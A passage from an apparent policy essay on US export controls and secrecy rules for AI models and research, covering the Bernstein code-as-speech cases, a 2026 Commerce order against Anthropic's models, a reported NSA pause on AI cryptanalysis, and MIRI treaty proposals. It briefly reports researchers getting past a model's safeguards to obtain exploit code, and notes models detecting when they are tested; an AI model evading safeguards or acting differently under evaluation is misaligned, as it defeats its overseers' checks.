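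Officials continued to treat computer files more strictly than print. Philip Karn, an engineer, got permission to export Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography* but not a disk containing the source code printed in it. A federal judge in Washington upheld that distinction in 1996. A foreigner with the book could type in the code, so the rule could only delay its use abroad.

On 6 May 1999, a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, so the government had to meet the usual standards for a prior restraint. It found that the export rules failed those standards because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion and did not provide for prompt court review. Harmon had found much the same faults in the arms rules 21 years earlier.

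That ruling is no longer law, because on 30 September the court agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion. In January 2000 the government relaxed the rules so that people could post encryption source code online if they notified officials. The rehearing never took place, and a district judge dismissed the case in 2003. In April 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the constitution protects source code as speech, but it did not decide whether the licensing rules were valid.

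EFF, which supported Bernstein's case, wrote in June 2026 that its legal challenge in the 1990s had helped establish that "code is speech", and that restricting access to AI models raised the same concerns. The old cases help someone who wants to publish a training method, because a method is an explanation that other researchers can read and discuss. They help less with model weights, since few people would learn an idea by reading a trillion numbers, and still less with a customer's access to a model on a company's server.

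### From weights to whole models

The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. It exempted open-weight models. BIS classified the controlled weights as 4E091. The E refers to the control list's technology category, so BIS was treating a file of weights as a form of information. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), BIS left open whether a model as a whole was technology.

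The rule also created no entry for the methods used to train the weights. A company could have needed a licence to send a finished model to a foreign office, but not to tell that office how to train one. BIS presumably expected most foreigners to have too few chips to use the methods, and the same rule restricted chip exports. The threshold is now outdated. According to Jared Kaplan, most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below it.

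The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never enforced the diffusion rule. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that in May 2025, the month companies were due to start complying, the official in charge of the bureau told enforcement staff to ignore it. The rule remained in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rescission also removed the entry for model weights.

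By then the Trump administration had briefly imposed a much broader control. On 12 June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wrote to Dario Amodei that Anthropic needed a licence to export its Mythos and Fable models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The wording explicitly included deemed exports, so Anthropic's foreign employees in California lost access along with customers abroad.

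Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public three days earlier. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, was available to a small group of organisations for defending computer systems. Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

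Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately, without public consultation. BIS had often used such letters for chips and chip-making equipment. This one cited a rule against supplying foreign military-intelligence agencies and a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) quotes an expert who said the Commerce Department had never used that power before.

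### What the letter covered, and how it ended

The letter did not cover training methods as such. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* lists the restricted acts as sending the models abroad, moving them between or within foreign countries, and releasing them to foreigners in the United States. The *Harvard Law Review* essay also concludes that the target was the models themselves. Under the letter, an Anthropic engineer could still have explained an optimizer to a foreign colleague without a licence, but would have needed one to give that colleague access to Fable to check the results.

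Export law was hard to apply even to the models. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the legal framework plausible and thought weights were the clearest thing for it to control. But a customer who asks Fable a question receives an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Mayer Brown cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS said that using software remotely was not an export. In January 2026 the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought BIS lacked that power.

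BIS does not treat giving a foreigner in the United States the version of ordinary software that a computer runs as a deemed export, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the human-readable source code from it. The government could argue that access to a model amounts to release of its training method because customers can extract the model's abilities through distillation. That argument is weaker than the one BIS already rejects for software, because distillation does not reveal the training method.

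The military-intelligence rule was also a poor match, because it concerns particular countries, including China and Russia, whereas Lutnick's order covered every foreigner, including Canadians and Britons. Mayer Brown accepts that Mythos's reported abilities gave officials a factual reason to worry about foreign intelligence services. That could justify some control, but it does not explain why the order had to cover every foreigner.

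Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations on an approved list and their foreign staff, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the restrictions on Fable remained and that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Meanwhile Anthropic trained an additional filter, which it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more requests that were harmless.

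On 30 June, after eighteen days, Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the announcement that a licence was "no longer required", including for deemed exports. A week before the withdrawal, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, had asked a federal court to strike down the order (The Next Web, 2026).

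The order probably did not keep much knowledge from anyone. Anthropic tested several weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and reported that they could find the same vulnerabilities and reproduce the one demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result, though it said government testers agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extremely strong. The order also had drawbacks, and Rozenshtein noted that it could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

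Members of Congress from both parties objected to the lack of a clear procedure. The Office of Representative Liccardo (2026) released a letter asking whether the Commerce Department had held the consultation and given the public notice that the law requires before officials identify an emerging technology for control. In August, five senators asked whether the administration would again use export law against foreigners inside the United States, and how a company could appeal (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026).

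### Could BIS list a training method?

BIS probably has the power to put some training methods on the control list. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers intangible information and lets officials control emerging technologies essential to national security. In January 2020 BIS listed software designed to train neural networks to analyse satellite images, and required a licence to export it anywhere except Canada. In September 2024 it listed know-how for making an advanced type of transistor, but let companies keep sharing it with foreign staff they already employed.

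A method also fits the legal definition of technology better than a chatbot's answers do. Mayer Brown observes that Lutnick did not identify any controlled item that the Anthropic models were needed to develop or use. For a training method, officials could at least name what it produces, a model with certain abilities. They could start with a holding category that BIS uses for items it has not yet placed in the regular list.

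Before controlling an emerging technology, officials have to consider whether foreigners are developing it, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and how well the control would stop it from spreading abroad. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) argues that many controls on AI software would fail on these grounds. The optimizer Muon supports this argument for published methods. Requiring Americans to get a licence before explaining Muon to foreigners would have accomplished nothing, because a Chinese company was already improving it in public.

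An unpublished method that works only in enormous training runs is a better candidate for export control. Few foreign groups could find it by experiment, and stopping leaks helps most when there are few competitors, so a control might delay them. Export law would also restrict the secret's owner, which trade secret law does not. A company can normally sell its method to a foreign firm or teach it to an overseas laboratory, but it would need a licence if the method were on the control list. An employee who took the idea abroad could face prosecution even if the employer did not object, although prosecutors would still have to prove what the employee had disclosed.

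A control-list entry for training methods would be hard to write. For much of the list, BIS controls only the information "required" to reach a stated level of performance, meaning the part peculiarly responsible for reaching it. That works for a machine whose speed or accuracy can be measured. Suppose the entry covered any optimizer that at least halved the computation needed to train a model. Muon needed about 52% as much as AdamW in Moonshot AI's experiments, so it would just miss the threshold, but it might meet it in a test at another scale. A researcher might not learn that a method needed a licence until after an expensive experiment, when foreign colleagues might already know the method.

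A broader entry, covering any information needed to train a frontier model, would avoid that problem by including almost everything. Much of this information is in textbooks, and companies would have to separate the public parts from the secret ones before foreign staff could join a meeting. They could keep records of who had seen what and restrict access to files, as defence contractors do. Foreign nationals make up a substantial part of the American AI workforce, so these precautions would affect ordinary research every day.

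AI models could disclose a controlled method. Just Security describes tests by the Law Reform Institute in which models from four American developers answered plain questions about weapons. Every model produced information that probably counted as technical data under the arms rules in at least one category. The testers did not build anything to check the answers. If BIS added training methods to its control list, a developer might similarly be exporting a controlled method when its model helped a foreign customer improve an optimizer. A private answer would not count as published merely because anyone could have asked the question.

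The publication exemption would exclude much of what a licence rule for training methods could still cover. The rule would restrict private teaching, transfers to foreign offices and sales of unpublished know-how, but it would not stop a university, an open-weight developer or a company from posting a method online, after which everyone could discuss it freely. It would mostly affect companies that already wanted to keep their methods secret. It might encourage some of them to publish minor methods so that their foreign staff could work on them without licences.

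BIS could try to write an exception. It already has exceptions for some encryption software and for files that let a machine make the main parts of a gun, both of which remain controlled in some circumstances after someone posts them. But those exceptions cover files that a computer can use directly, and a paper explaining a training method is much closer to ordinary scientific speech. Requiring a licence to post such a paper would be a prior restraint, and so would the clearance rules proposed for cryptography in 2026 if they were compulsory.

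Officials would therefore need a narrow definition of the dangerous methods, a quick decision and a court hearing at which they had to prove the danger. The *Progressive* case suggests that a judge might accept evidence of that danger for a weapon of mass destruction. It would be much harder to show that a 10% saving in computing power would cause serious and immediate harm. If the government won an order blocking publication, the order could last only until somebody else published the method, and a foreign company such as DeepSeek would not need American permission to publish its own discovery.

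## The NSA's 2026 request to pause AI cryptography research

Several news organisations reported that in the autumn of 2026 the NSA asked leading American AI companies to stop using their models to look for weaknesses in encryption. Most public information about the request comes from unnamed people. Two of the companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, have confirmed only that they found weaknesses, told the government and are keeping the details secret.

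VandeHei traces the affair to private conversations that began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken modern encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work.

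The request became public on 3 December. According to Faisal's *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026), *The New York Times* wrote that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt the research and leave any further work to a small team working closely with the agency. Three days later, Reuters reported that Google had also paused. The Reuters story, published by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), also described rules the NSA was considering.

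| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| From summer | Companies report their progress to the government | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm reporting weaknesses but give no dates |
| October | Anthropic pauses | One unnamed source |
| November | Google pauses | Two unnamed sources |
| Reported 30 November | OpenAI pauses | Unnamed sources; starting date unknown |
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes papers on lattice cryptography | On the record |
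| 2 December | The NSA calls for faster encryption upgrades | On the record |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI issue a joint statement | On the record |
| 6 December | Reuters describes possible rules | Two unnamed sources |

Reuters's sources said that all three companies had paused, but VandeHei wrote the same day that it was unclear whether all of them had. Both accounts could be right, for example if a small team carried on in contact with the NSA and insiders disagreed about whether that counted as a pause.

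The companies also had reasons to agree to a request that nobody could legally enforce. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. In June the Commerce Department had used export law to block foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. A company that wants to release its next model has good reason to stay friendly with the government, much as Xerox did in 1989 when it wanted an export licence.

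### The warning and the joint statement

On 2 December the NSA told the owners of the government's classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses ciphers designed to withstand quantum computers. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that an order President Trump signed in June had given agencies until 2035 to finish. The NSA cited discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to it and warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted messages to read later. Upgrading does not protect messages that have already been recorded, so a secret that must last twenty years may be at risk even if its owner upgrades tomorrow.

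*NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) points out that the agency did not name the companies or the vulnerable algorithms. In a separate statement with two other federal cybersecurity offices, the agency said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". This confused people who had just heard that they must upgrade immediately. Rumours that AI was about to settle a famous problem in computer science had already alarmed investors, and the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply.

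*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how the government and the companies coordinated their statements on 5 December to calm people. An unnamed American official told Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, "People don't need to hoard food."

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) wrote in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted officials about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. The companies did not mention a pause in the statement.

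The companies were moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. The change is expensive, so it is better evidence than their wording of how seriously they took the findings.

Officials could hardly persuade anyone to hurry without revealing that a weakness existed, which would help a rival. Anthropic and OpenAI narrowed the search further by explaining that the weaknesses were mathematical and that the post-quantum standards rely on different principles. A foreign codebreaker would probably then look for the weaknesses in the older public-key systems. The NSA gave another clue in its guidance by suggesting RSA with 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet be upgraded. It would be unlikely to recommend this if it thought RSA was about to be broken at every key size.

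### The lattice papers that Anthropic published

Anthropic was much more open about another set of discoveries. On 30 November it published papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind several post-quantum standards. Its unreleased Claude models had found a new theoretical attack.

Many lattice systems hide a secret in equations that are slightly wrong. Suppose the secret numbers are 2 and 5, and all calculations keep only the remainder after dividing by 17. The secret's owner picks the multipliers 3 and 4 and computes 3 × 2 + 4 × 5 = 26, which leaves a remainder of 9. The owner adds a small random error, say 1, and publishes the multipliers with the result, 10. For a second equation, the owner picks 6 and 1, gets a remainder of 0, adds an error of −1 and publishes 16.

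Without the errors, anyone could solve the two equations with school algebra. An attacker who tries this on the published numbers gets the wrong answer, 5 and 3. With only two secret numbers, the attacker could try every possibility, but nobody has published a practical way to recover hundreds of them. The error-free results form a regular grid of points in many dimensions, called a lattice, and the attacker has to find the grid point closest to the published results.

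In an unstructured lattice, all the multipliers are random, so a system with 512 secret numbers and 512 equations needs 262,144 of them. A structured lattice needs only 512, because the designer creates the other rows by shifting the first one and changing some signs. This saves space and time but gives an attacker a pattern to exploit.

Anthropic's attack works on certain structured lattices and needs a quantum computer. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) states that the attack would need astronomical resources to threaten systems now in use. The attack does not improve on known methods for breaking mainstream lattice systems with ordinary computers, and it does not affect unstructured lattices. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new group of independent cryptographers, judged that the method would need far more computing power than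 existing attacks, which are already impractical. Anthropic said the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices".

The company had shown its work to the review group and the government before publishing it. After publication, other researchers could check the mathematics in public, which they cannot do with the withheld findings. On 2 December, Sabin could not tell whether the NSA's warning concerned the lattice papers. Three days later, the companies said that the warning was about the withheld weaknesses and that the two sets of discoveries were unrelated.

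Anthropic therefore published an attack on the systems people are moving to and withheld weaknesses in some of the systems they are leaving. This makes sense because cryptographers need to find flaws in a replacement before it is widely used, while details of a weakness in a system that banks still use would mostly help attackers until the banks upgrade. The published attack was also far from practical, and outsiders can't be confident that this is true of the withheld weaknesses.

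The papers came out well after Anthropic had reportedly paused. The researchers may have finished the work earlier, or the pause may not have covered lattices. A pause that covered lattices would stop the companies from testing the replacements while the NSA was telling everyone to adopt them.

### Clearances, a first look and limits on users

According to Reuters, the NSA has shared three proposals with the companies. Reuters could not establish whether the agency intended them as formal requirements, how widely they would apply, or who would enforce them.

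People in the AI industry would need an American security clearance, which involves a background check, to do sensitive cryptography work. The government often requires clearances for contractors on secret projects but has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. A clearance normally requires American citizenship, so companies would have to seek exemptions for foreign researchers or give the work to Americans. One source said that if the government classified their discoveries, some foreign cryptographers might lose access to them. However, the executive order on classification would not normally cover a company's independent research unless the government had control of it, for example through a contract with the NSA.

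The NSA would see any significant findings from AI codebreaking before others did. Anthropic and OpenAI already gave the government early notice of the weaknesses they found, so the main change would be to make this compulsory. Reuters does not explain what counts as significant, how long the agency could hold a finding, or whether it could stop a company from telling the maker of a vulnerable product. The last point is especially important because the NSA also breaks foreign codes. It could use the delay to read messages protected by the weak system while banks and hospitals kept using it without warning.

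Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, gives a reason to take that conflict seriously. The NSA secretly influenced a government standard for generating keys, and the standards agency withdrew it after Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013. That case does not show that the NSA would misuse an early report. The NSA's public call for upgrades in December suggests that it would not, since foreign governments can follow the same advice.

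**Limits on users.** Companies would limit how customers can use commercial models to attack cryptographic algorithms. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are already strengthening safeguards on their commercial and internal models to keep them from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. A developer can train a model to refuse such requests or run a filter that blocks them.

Researchers test a cipher by trying to break it, so a student checking a new design and a spy looking for a flaw may ask an AI model the same question. The filter that Anthropic added to Fable 5 after the export dispute in June also blocked more harmless requests. On 8 December, Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) went further than Reuters and described an NSA directive that would cut academics off from AI tools for encryption research.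 If the directive did apply to universities, both academics and spies could still download a foreign open-weight model.

### Would stopping the research buy time?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came closest to acknowledging the NSA's role on the record. On a podcast released on 6 December, he called codebreaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide how companies conduct it and "who sees what when". He said this would need "a new level of closeness in partnership" (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI's Altman says US government to oversee cryptography*). He accepted the government's authority but did not explain why stopping the research would be wise.

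OpenAI had sounded less comfortable the day before. In their joint statement, OpenAI and Anthropic cited Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries, and noted that other countries also have research laboratories.

Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports closer coordination between companies and intelligence agencies. She thinks researchers should disclose weaknesses carefully so that the people responsible for a system have time to repair it. But she distinguishes this caution from slowing down discovery. People trust modern ciphers because researchers have spent decades openly trying to break them, and she doubts that a few laboratories or one country can contain a mathematical discovery. The magazine that published her article disclosed that she co-founded a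 company that sells encryption products, but her argument is also common among cryptographers without that interest.

The security researcher Christopher Soghoian told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." He expects foreign AI companies to do whatever research Americans cannot. IBM and the NSA did keep differential cryptanalysis to themselves for about sixteen years, so a near-monopoly is possible when few people are looking for new attacks. In 2026, far more people could look for them with the help of an AI model.

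One of Reuters's sources compared the nearly two months Anthropic had lost with estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. If the same gap applied to codebreaking, the pause would have used up about two-thirds of the lead. This calculation is rough because the estimates compare released models, while the weaknesses were found with unreleased ones.

The argument for a pause is that no one can steal a discovery before it is made. CyberScoop reported that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, described the broader American approach to AI as "buying time for our systems to become more secure", though he was not talking about the pause. Whether a pause buys time depends on how an adversary is likely to learn of a weakness.

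Suppose a foreign agency has a chance r per year of finding a particular weakness by its own work. If an American company finds it, the agency also has a chance s per year of stealing it. Upgrading vulnerable systems takes T years without the company's discovery, and a shorter time, U, if the discovery makes people hurry. The agency's chance of learning the weakness before the upgrade is complete is then:

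```
with a pause:      1 − exp(−rT)
without a pause:   1 − exp(−(r + s)U)
```

The two chances are equal when U = T × r / (r + s). Suppose, for illustration, that r is 0.2, s is 0.1 and T is three years. The agency then has a 45% chance of succeeding despite the pause, and continuing the research does better only if it shortens the upgrade to less than two years. If theft is much easier, with s at 0.4, the research has to shorten the upgrade to less than one year.

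A pause therefore looks better than research to someone who mainly fears theft, but not to someone who expects rediscovery. People have already had the December warning to hurry, so one more discovery might not speed them up much, which favours the pause. But they might learn from it which systems to replace first, or that a replacement is also weak. The calculation leaves out that benefit, as well as any intelligence the NSA gains from knowing a weakness that others do not.

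Critics were also unhappy with how the government had handled the matter. Castro cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 Clinton administration proposal for an encryption device that would have let the government obtain users' keys. Matt Blaze, a computer scientist, found a serious flaw in the device, and the administration eventually dropped the plan. If AI researchers need clearances, fewer people like Blaze will be free to check what the government recommends. Soghoian told Democracy Now! that experts had long expected to replace today's encryption, but that officials should have given people much clearer information and not rushed them into it.

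Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, called cooperation between the companies and the government "essential to America's commercial leadership and our national security". In the remarks that Caputo and colleagues quote, he did not mention a pause.

### How the request differs from the 1981 review

| | Voluntary review, 1981 | Reported pause, 2026 | Possible rules, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
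| What it restricts | Publication of finished papers | The research itself | Who does the research, who hears of it first and what customers can ask a model |
| Parties | A few dozen academics | Three companies | AI companies and their customers; full reach unknown |
| Appeal | A panel of five, whose opinion bound nobody | None reported | None reported |
| Foreign staff | No clearance needed to write or submit a paper | No rule reported | Clearance or an exemption needed for sensitive work |

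An author whose paper the NSA reviewed in 1981 had already made the discovery and could publish it even if the NSA objected. A pause stops research before the discovery is made, so it also prevents discoveries that would have been harmless or would have helped defenders. Nobody can later count the discoveries a pause prevented, whereas the NSA could count the papers it had asked authors to change.

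Dealing with three companies is easier than finding everyone who might have a draft. Company managers can stop a project and restrict access to its results, which no university could have done with Hellman's work. But an agreement among so few companies depends heavily on each one, and a company that kept working could gain a lead over the two that stopped.

Wallerstein thought three conditions made voluntary review workable for cryptography. Two still apply, since few organisations are involved and the NSA understands the subject. The third was that problem papers were rare, which is now doubtful because two companies separately found serious weaknesses within months and their models are still improving.

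The companies also know things that the academics of 1981 did not. They have the findings and the models that produced them, so they can judge whether a weakness is real, but they are less able to judge which foreign systems the NSA wants to keep reading. An appeal panel with access to both kinds of information could weigh the agency's reasons against the needs of banks and hospitals, but none of the reports mentions such a panel.

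The clearance proposal would differ most from the earlier system. Adi Shamir, an Israeli, helped to invent RSA at MIT. Under the 1981 review, a foreign researcher in his position could do the work, send the NSA a copy and publish. A clearance rule might require an AI company to keep that researcher off the project from the start, and a laboratory abroad could still offer them a job.

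## Proposals to review or ban publication of AI capability research

The rules the NSA was reportedly considering in late 2026 would cover only AI research on cryptography. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want governments to restrict research on making AI more capable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty that the United States and China would lead. The treaty would stop everyone from building superintelligence, which the paper defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, until researchers can build it safely.

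They concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist. But they argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the restrictions. A reader who thinks the chance is far smaller will probably conclude that the restrictions would do more harm than good.

### What the draft would restrict

The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require inspectors' approval for any above 10²². Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so it would have been illegal. Nobody could keep more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide outside a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

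The draft also restricts research on:

- methods of training general-purpose AI that would significantly raise its capabilities or dramatically cut the computation it needs;
- ways to spread training over many places, or otherwise evade the limits;
- better manufacturing of AI chips;
- faster or more efficient AI chip designs.

Some of this work would make AI more capable, and some would make violations harder to detect. More efficient chips, for example, use less electricity, so a secret data centre using them would be easier to hide. Scher and colleagues want to encourage work on particular uses, such as drug discovery and climate modelling, as long as it does not advance AI's general abilities.

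Officials would classify restricted research as either controlled or prohibited. Controlled work could continue if its results were available for review. Countries would have to prevent prohibited work, and could not fund, teach, host or publish it.

The draft lists optimizers among the methods it covers but does not define a "dramatic" saving. Officials would have to decide whether the term applied to Muon, the optimizer that matched the standard method with about 52% of the computation. Even if they let researchers publish Muon, a developer could not use it in a run above 10²² operations until it was on a list of approved techniques.

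### Why limits on chips would wear out

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by two-thirds each year. If that continued, a developer could use better methods to get around a fixed limit on hardware. The draft allows unmonitored clusters of up to 16 H100s. The table shows how long a cluster of that size, running constantly at full speed, would take to train a model as capable as one that needs 10²⁴ operations today.

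| Years of progress at the past rate | Operations needed | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 1 day |

Inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were. Progress can also be sudden. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress. An approach to AI outside deep learning might need far less hardware from the start.

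The table probably overstates the speed of progress, because researchers need chips to test ideas and the treaty would limit their chips. Tadepalli estimates that a laboratory with a tenth of the computing power progresses about 35% as fast. At that rate, the saving that takes four years in the table would take more than eleven.

But many useful experiments are small. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the new methods used in two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of them with fewer than eight H100s' worth of computing power, or around 10²¹ operations in total, which eight H100s can do in a day and a half. These experiments would have been below both of the treaty's limits, which is a good argument for restricting research as well as chips. It also means inspectors would struggle to find people who broke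 the rules.

### Who would decide, and where they would start

A technical body with a representative from each member country would interpret and revise the boundaries of restricted research. In an emergency, its director-general could make immediate changes that last thirty days. Keeping a change longer would require approval from an executive council, which would initially consist of the United States and China, each with a veto. Researchers could ask for a boundary to be clarified or moved, but the article on research gives them no appeal. The NSA's voluntary review had an appeal panel and let the author decide whether to publish.

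Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could start by restricting the publication and funding of research. They reason that most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, so making dangerous work socially unacceptable would discourage many of them.

The NSA concentrated on grants and papers in the 1970s, when academic cryptographers depended on federal money. Frontier AI companies pay for their own research and already keep much of it secret. A ban that began with publication would mainly restrain universities and open-weight developers such as DeepSeek, while the companies with the most hardware continued their research in private. Funding restrictions that also applied to private investors could affect those companies more.

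### Submitting results before publication

Scher's 2026 paper is about how governments could check whether other countries were obeying such rules. It lists 28 mechanisms, including compulsory prepublication review for "high-risk" organisations and researchers, defined as those who do permitted work that resembles banned research or have the skills and equipment to do banned research. The paper's examples include OpenAI and Anthropic.

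If officials combined this review with two of Scher's other proposals, a project on a new optimizer might go like this:

1. The researchers register their plan, and the authority checks whether the work is likely to break the rules.
2. As they work, an AI program reads their code and reports anything that looks like a banned method, without showing the rest to human inspectors.
3. They send the finished paper to the authority before publishing it. A classifier, a program that sorts documents into categories, might do the initial check.
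4. The authority decides whether the paper contains banned research.

Scher admits that it is hard to predict what a research project will lead to. The NSA had the same trouble with Ronald Rivest's grant application. Registering plans would mostly prevent accidental violations and make deliberate ones harder to excuse.

A classifier would reduce the number of papers people had to review, but they would still have many to read. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers submit 10,000 papers a year and 100 contain banned work. A classifier that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the others would send 590 papers to human reviewers, compared with the roughly 90 a year that the NSA received in the 1980s. About five-sixths of the 590 would be harmless. The classifier would also miss five banned papers, possibly including a breakthrough that looked nothing like its training examples.

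Scher sets no deadline for a decision and describes no way to appeal it, but recognises that review would come too late if researchers had already shared their work. Computer scientists often develop code in public, and Scher writes that this would have to change in high-risk areas.

Review would also give the authority a collection of the ideas it was trying to restrict. Under the 2025 draft, each country would report accidental discoveries of restricted methods to the technical body, which must pass everything it receives to the American and Chinese governments. If a report explained the method, these two governments, the best able to use it, would have it while everyone else was forbidden to publish it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information.

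### Looking for research that nobody submitted

Outside testers could look for violations by measuring what AI models can do. If everyone obeyed the limits on chips and research, new models should stop improving. A model that suddenly did much better would suggest that its developer had used a banned method or more computing power than allowed.

This evidence would be weak, because researchers cannot reliably predict a model's abilities from the resources used to train it, and models increasingly detect when they are being tested. An old model can also improve because someone finds a better way to prompt it, which the draft treaty does not count as a change to training methods. Scher therefore treats an unexplained gain only as a reason to investigate. Testers also need access to the model, so they could not catch a project that stayed secret.

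Checking the training code used on large clusters looks more promising. A covert group might invent a method on a few hidden chips but still need a large data centre to get the full benefit. Inspectors at monitored data centres could look for previously unknown methods. The group would escape this check only if it had a large secret data centre.

| Other check | What it could find | Main weakness |
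|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers, with rewards and asylum | Secret projects that employ many people | Small or loyal teams |
| Inspectors based inside companies | Banned work at known organisations | Work done elsewhere |
| Monitoring what people ask AI models to do | AI systems doing banned research | Disguised requests and unmonitored chips |
| Signed statements from several employees | Violations that staff are unwilling to deny | A determined, well-organised cheat |

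Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult problem, and expects it to get worse as AI systems take over more of the research. Today, a government that wants to hide a project needs both chips and rare experts, who might reveal it. Once AI can do the experts' work, the government needs only the chips and a copy of a capable model.

### Atomic secrets and patent secrecy

Both MIRI texts cite the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent. Under the 1946 version, all data on manufacturing atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power was secret unless a government commission decided that publishing it was safe. A private scientist could therefore create a government secret by accident. The National Nuclear Security Administration now decides in practice which data the restrictions cover, and Scher and colleagues want the technical body they propose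 to do the same for AI.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) compares chips to fissile material and algorithms to nuclear science. It cites an early success for secrecy, when physicists led by Leo Szilard withheld papers that might have helped Germany build a bomb. One of the papers showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Withholding the paper helped because the Germans had made a mistake. DeepSeek, by contrast, found a simple method that worked for training reasoning models, even though OpenAI had kept its method secret.

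The later nuclear record is also hard to interpret. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and no terrorist group is known to have one. Mark and Scher suggest that secrecy may have indirectly helped limit the spread of these weapons, but note that the basic science was public before the war and that building a bomb took enormous infrastructure. Control of uranium and plutonium could explain much of the limited spread.

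Controlling chips alone may not be enough, because better training methods can keep reducing the number a developer needs, whereas even a clever bomb design needs kilograms of fissile material. This difference supports MIRI's case for restricting algorithms, but it weakens the nuclear precedent, because AI controls would have to rely more on secrecy than nuclear controls do.

AI would also be harder than nuclear technology to separate from ordinary commerce. Congress had to revise the Atomic Energy Act in 1954 to give companies access to some of the secret data so they could build a civilian nuclear industry. General AI methods already have millions of civilian users, and a hospital's chatbot may be trained with the same optimizer as a superintelligence project.

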